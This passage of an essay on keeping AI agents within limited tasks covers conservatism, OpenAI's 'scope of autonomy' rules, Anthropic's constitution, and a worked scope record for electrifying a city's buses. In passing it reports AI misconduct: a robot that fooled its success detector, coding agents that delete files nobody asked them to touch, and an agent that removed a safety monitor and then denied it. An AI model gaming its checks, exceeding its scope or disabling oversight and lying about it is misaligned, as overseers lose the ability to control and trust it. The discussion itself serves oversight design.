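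Yudkowsky's approach also includes conservatism, which means staying close to examples that people have already approved. A conservative system that had seen 20 good burritos would make another much like them, so nobody would need to think of giving it a poisonous burrito as a bad example. Conservatism is better suited to tasks that people have done many times than to a search for something new, such as a cure for cancer.

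A researcher who commented on the page doubted that designers had to solve most of these problems separately. He preferred that people reject plans with huge side effects, so that the system would learn to avoid them. He thought that experiments would have to show how hard this was. Language models have since partly supported his view, because every current model has learned without a special rule that it shouldn't run people over. But coding agents still have trouble with the "and then stop" part, and some delete files nobody asked them to delete.

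### Building a diamond factory

In an online discussion of MIRI's warnings, an engineer asked why anyone would tell an AI system to make as many diamonds as possible. He would instead give it a series of small jobs, such as planning the layout of a diamond factory to meet stated requirements and ordering the equipment. During construction, the system could compare each day's work with the plans. Later it could empty and clean one particular machine.

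Each job has a result that somebody can check. The engineer also wanted fences to keep robots in their work area, timers to cut off control, and separate software to block any job unlike those the model was trained on. Accidents would still happen, as they do with all industrial equipment, but these measures would limit the damage.

A defender of MIRI's view replied that a sensible developer would work this way and use the weakest system that could do each job. But time may be short, and people may not understand some parts of the task when they start.

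People can deal with this by dividing the work as it goes along, as in Ought's proposal. A good employee whose boss asks her to set up a European division also works this way. She brings back several plans before signing any leases, because each plan would rule out different things later.

The checks themselves can fail. The researcher who commented on the pink-car test retold a story from Chelsea Finn, who works on robot learning. Her group had shown a robot how to put a block in a slot and trained it to recognise success. The robot then held the block far from the slot, but in a position that made it look to the cameras as if it were inside. Adding data on the robot's joint positions fixed the problem. Small steps make such errors easier to find because a person can look at the block, while a forecast of electricity demand is harder to inspect.

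Someone also has to choose how to divide the goal into smaller tasks. A government that starts by asking for a plan to electrify buses has already decided to treat transport emissions as a problem with engines. If it had asked how to reduce the need for travel, the tasks would have been different. Checking every later step carefully won't reveal that the first choice was poor.

### A scope of autonomy

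OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) is the company's public description of how its models should behave. The October 2025 version applies the idea of limited tasks by requiring an agent to work within a "scope of autonomy" that it and the user both understand. The scope covers which sub-goals the agent may pursue, which side effects are acceptable (including what money it may spend and what data it may use), and when it must pause for clarification or approval.

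A product's design can set the scope, as when a programmer switches on an option that lets the agent change her code directly. For a larger job, the agent and the user can negotiate the scope, as a consulting firm does with a client. OpenAI suggests a written record with fields for the permitted tools and any limits on their use, the maximum cost, the deadline and further details in plain language. Every scope needs a shutdown timer. When it runs out, the agent stops until the user confirms a new scope.

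In one example, a user asks an assistant to book everything for a business trip to London from 15 to 18 March, with a hotel near Canary Wharf. Before booking, the assistant proposes a $4,000 budget and a 24-hour deadline, and says it assumes the user prefers non-stop flights. The user can correct all this in a few seconds. But the proposal contains only what the assistant thought of. If neither of them thinks about whether the tickets are refundable, the user's approval won't settle that question.

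The agent may not go outside the scope, even when that seems to be in the user's interest. It has to ask for a wider scope instead. If it passes work to other agents, they have to keep to the same scope and obey any order to stop.

Within the scope, a separate rule required the agent to keep side effects small, especially irreversible ones. For instance, if a user wants her old promotional emails deleted, the agent should offer to archive them instead, so that she can recover any she needs. Other precautions include making backups and testing a step before carrying it out. The agent has to judge which changes would be a bad surprise, but nobody has to quantify all the changes an action causes, as an impact penalty would require.

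Another advantage of a written record is that ordinary software can enforce parts of it. A payment card with a $4,000 limit works whether or not the agent understands the limit or cares about it. This matters because agents don't always respect controls. In October 2026, OpenAI disclosed that one of its agents had removed a safety monitor and then denied it, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*. But a payment card can't enforce every part of the record, such as an instruction to avoid upsetting the neighbours.

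### Judgment where instructions run out

OpenAI's October 2026 revision of the Model Spec puts more weight on the model's judgment, but warns that a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants" undermines people's ability to choose for themselves (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*).

If the user has overlooked a consequence, the model should consider how she might react to it and tell her about it. For example, someone who asks for help with an angry email may regret sending it. The model can point this out, but it shouldn't treat its prediction that she will regret sending the email as her decision not to send it.

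This is a sensible answer to the danger of an agent making choices for its principal, but it still depends on what the agent can foresee. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes OpenAI's version of minimising harm as respecting firm safety limits and considering an action's foreseeable consequences. In 1930, the foreseeable consequences of using CFCs would not have included the damage they caused.

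The revision also made the rule on side effects a user-level rule, which a user can override by saying so explicitly. In 2025 it was a "root" rule, which neither users nor developers could override. Mowshowitz was sad to see this change, but he also mentions an assessment by Anthropic's model Claude Opus that it makes no practical difference. That assessment has some merit, because the old rule applied only within the agreed scope, and a user could already agree to a scope with large side effects. But the change makes it easier for a user in a hurry to give up the protection without thinking about which side effects she is accepting.

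Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, relies more on judgment from the start. Mowshowitz contrasts its emphasis on character and virtue with OpenAI's rules of action. In the constitution, Anthropic asks Claude to interpret instructions neither too literally nor too liberally, and to attend to people's underlying goals and unstated standards. Suppose a transport manager asks for a cheaper bus timetable. Her underlying goal is to run a decent service within her budget, and she might expect, without saying so, that hospital staff can still get home after the night shift. A cheaper timetable that left those staff without a bus home would meet neither her goal nor her unstated standard.

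The two companies' guidance is more similar than the contrast between rules and character suggests. Anthropic also wants Claude to act like a conscientious professional who stays within what people have asked for and authorised. Because stopping for an answer can waste a lot of time on a long task, Anthropic advises Claude to look for ways to keep working, such as making choices that are easy to reverse. It considers a pause most worthwhile just before a destructive action. It also keeps some firm rules for cases where the stakes are especially high.

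OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) makes a partly political case for writing down more of the rules. It argues that a model won't know which trade-offs to make between people's values just because it is more intelligent. If the only rule were "be helpful and safe", the public would have nothing specific to debate and the model would make all the decisions. OpenAI also thinks ambiguity does more harm as models act more on their own. The argument for written rules seems right for shared goals such as climate policy, where people need to know what an agent will treat as permitted before they can object. It is weaker for a private errand, since the user can complain about the result.

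Both documents describe how the companies want their models to behave, but the models don't always behave that way. OpenAI acknowledged in October 2026 that its models didn't yet fully follow the revised guidance. In OpenAI's earlier tests, newer models complied better than older ones, although OpenAI attributes a small part of the improvement to judging the older models by more recent rules.

### A scope record for a city's buses

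Suppose a city wants to replace its 300 diesel buses with electric ones. It asks an agent to plan the first stage, and they agree on the following record. All the figures are invented.

| Field | What the city and the agent agree |
|---|---|
| Sub-goals | Recommend which routes to convert first, and draft an order for 40 buses |
| Permitted tools | Timetables, fuel records, depot drawings and a route simulator |
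| Limits on the tools | The agent can read the city's records but not change them, and it can't place orders |
| Maximum cost | $20,000 for computing and data |
| Acceptable side effects | Up to ten hours of the depot managers' time |
| Latest time | 5 p.m. on 30 April, when all work stops |
| Pauses | Before contacting anyone outside the transport department; if a route would lose service; at the end of the stage |

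This is a far better instruction than "electrify the buses". The agent can't commit the city to a contract, and its own work will cost no more than $20,000. But the record is still incomplete.

| What the record omits | Which pause would catch it |
|---|---|
| Cold weather reduces a bus's range | The pause for lost service, if the agent simulates a winter day |
| A larger grid connection may take years | The pause before outside contact, if the agent wants to call the grid company |
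| Chargers may disturb people in the flats next door | The review at the end, if somebody who knows the site reads the plan |
| The old buses may go on polluting in another city | None |
| A tram line might be a better use of the money | None |

Cold weather shows how much depends on the agent. Suppose each battery supplies 320 kilowatt-hours. A bus that uses 1.2 kilowatt-hours per kilometre in spring can travel about 267 kilometres. If heating raises consumption to 2 kilowatt-hours per kilometre in January, the range drops to 160 kilometres. A bus that has to cover 220 kilometres a day would pass a test based on spring weather but run out of charge on its route in winter. The city agreed to a pause for lost service, but the pause is triggered only if the agent thinks to test the bus under January conditions.

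Requiring the agent to ask before general kinds of action, such as contacting outsiders or spending money, can catch an omission that nobody foresaw. Nobody wrote a rule about electricity supply, but the agent would soon need to contact the grid company about the connection, and it would have to ask an official first. The request would alert the official to the problem.

The old buses are different, because the agent can plan the new ones without deciding what to do with the old ones. If the city sells all 300 to a poorer city that would otherwise have bought cleaner vehicles, emissions will fall in the first city and rise in the second. An official at the final review will notice this only if the plan mentions it or she is already thinking about it.

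The city could improve the record by requiring the agent to list, at every pause, effects and decisions that the record doesn't cover. A capable model would probably mention the old buses, and might well mention trams. The official would then get new information along with the request for approval, and she could add the old buses to the next stage's record. The list would still omit anything that neither she nor the model had thought of.

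### What the pauses cost

Pausing for approval delays the project. If it has 12 stages and the city council approves one at each monthly meeting, the approvals take a year, even if the agent finishes each stage in a day. A diesel bus that emits about 1.1 kilograms of carbon dioxide per kilometre and travels 60,000 kilometres a year emits 66 tonnes a year. A year's delay for the whole fleet would add nearly 20,000 tonnes. The council could let officials approve the routine stages, or have the agent prepare the next stage while it waits, but either would give the council a little less control.

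More frequent pauses can also make each one less useful. OpenAI warns that people who have to confirm many trivial actions may get used to confirming everything. Suppose a project involves 1,000 actions, ten of them harmful. An official who has to approve all 1,000 soon stops reading carefully and catches only two of the harmful ones. If the agent instead sends her the 50 that look riskiest, and these include eight of the harmful ones, she might catch about seven. This works only if the agent is good at telling which actions are risky.

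Some harms appear only when separate pieces of work are combined. Suppose the city has three depots and a different agent plans the chargers for each. Every depot needs 4 megawatts overnight, and the local substation has 10 megawatts to spare. Each plan is fine by itself, but together they need 12. Giving all three agents the same scope, as OpenAI's rule requires, doesn't prevent this overload unless somebody also sets a limit for the total.

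The diamond factory could have a worse version of this problem. The engineer who proposed it wondered whether the diamonds might end up in missiles. An agent that empties and cleans one machine can't know, and no step would look wrong to the person checking it. So somebody has to review the purpose of the whole project as well as its parts, and that person needs to see more of the project than any single agent does.

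People will also want to give agents wider scope, because a company that lets its agent act without approval will finish before a competitor that checks every stage, if nothing goes wrong. Products are already moving in this direction. OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) describes always-on agents that take "ongoing responsibility" for parts of a user's life. The user gives them goals and defines what they can do on their own, and a separate check takes place before they act. A standing responsibility has no natural end, so a shutdown timer suits it less well than it suits a task such as a trip to London.

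Success adds to the pressure to drop reviews, often by more than it should. Suppose an agent has completed 50 stages without causing harm, and the city is considering dropping the reviews. An agent that causes harm in an average of one stage in 100 would still have a 61% chance of a clean record after 50, if the stages were independent. The record also covers only the kind of work the agent has done so far. If that work was planning bus routes, the record is some evidence that the agent can plan another route, but very little evidence about what it would do with control of the electricity grid.
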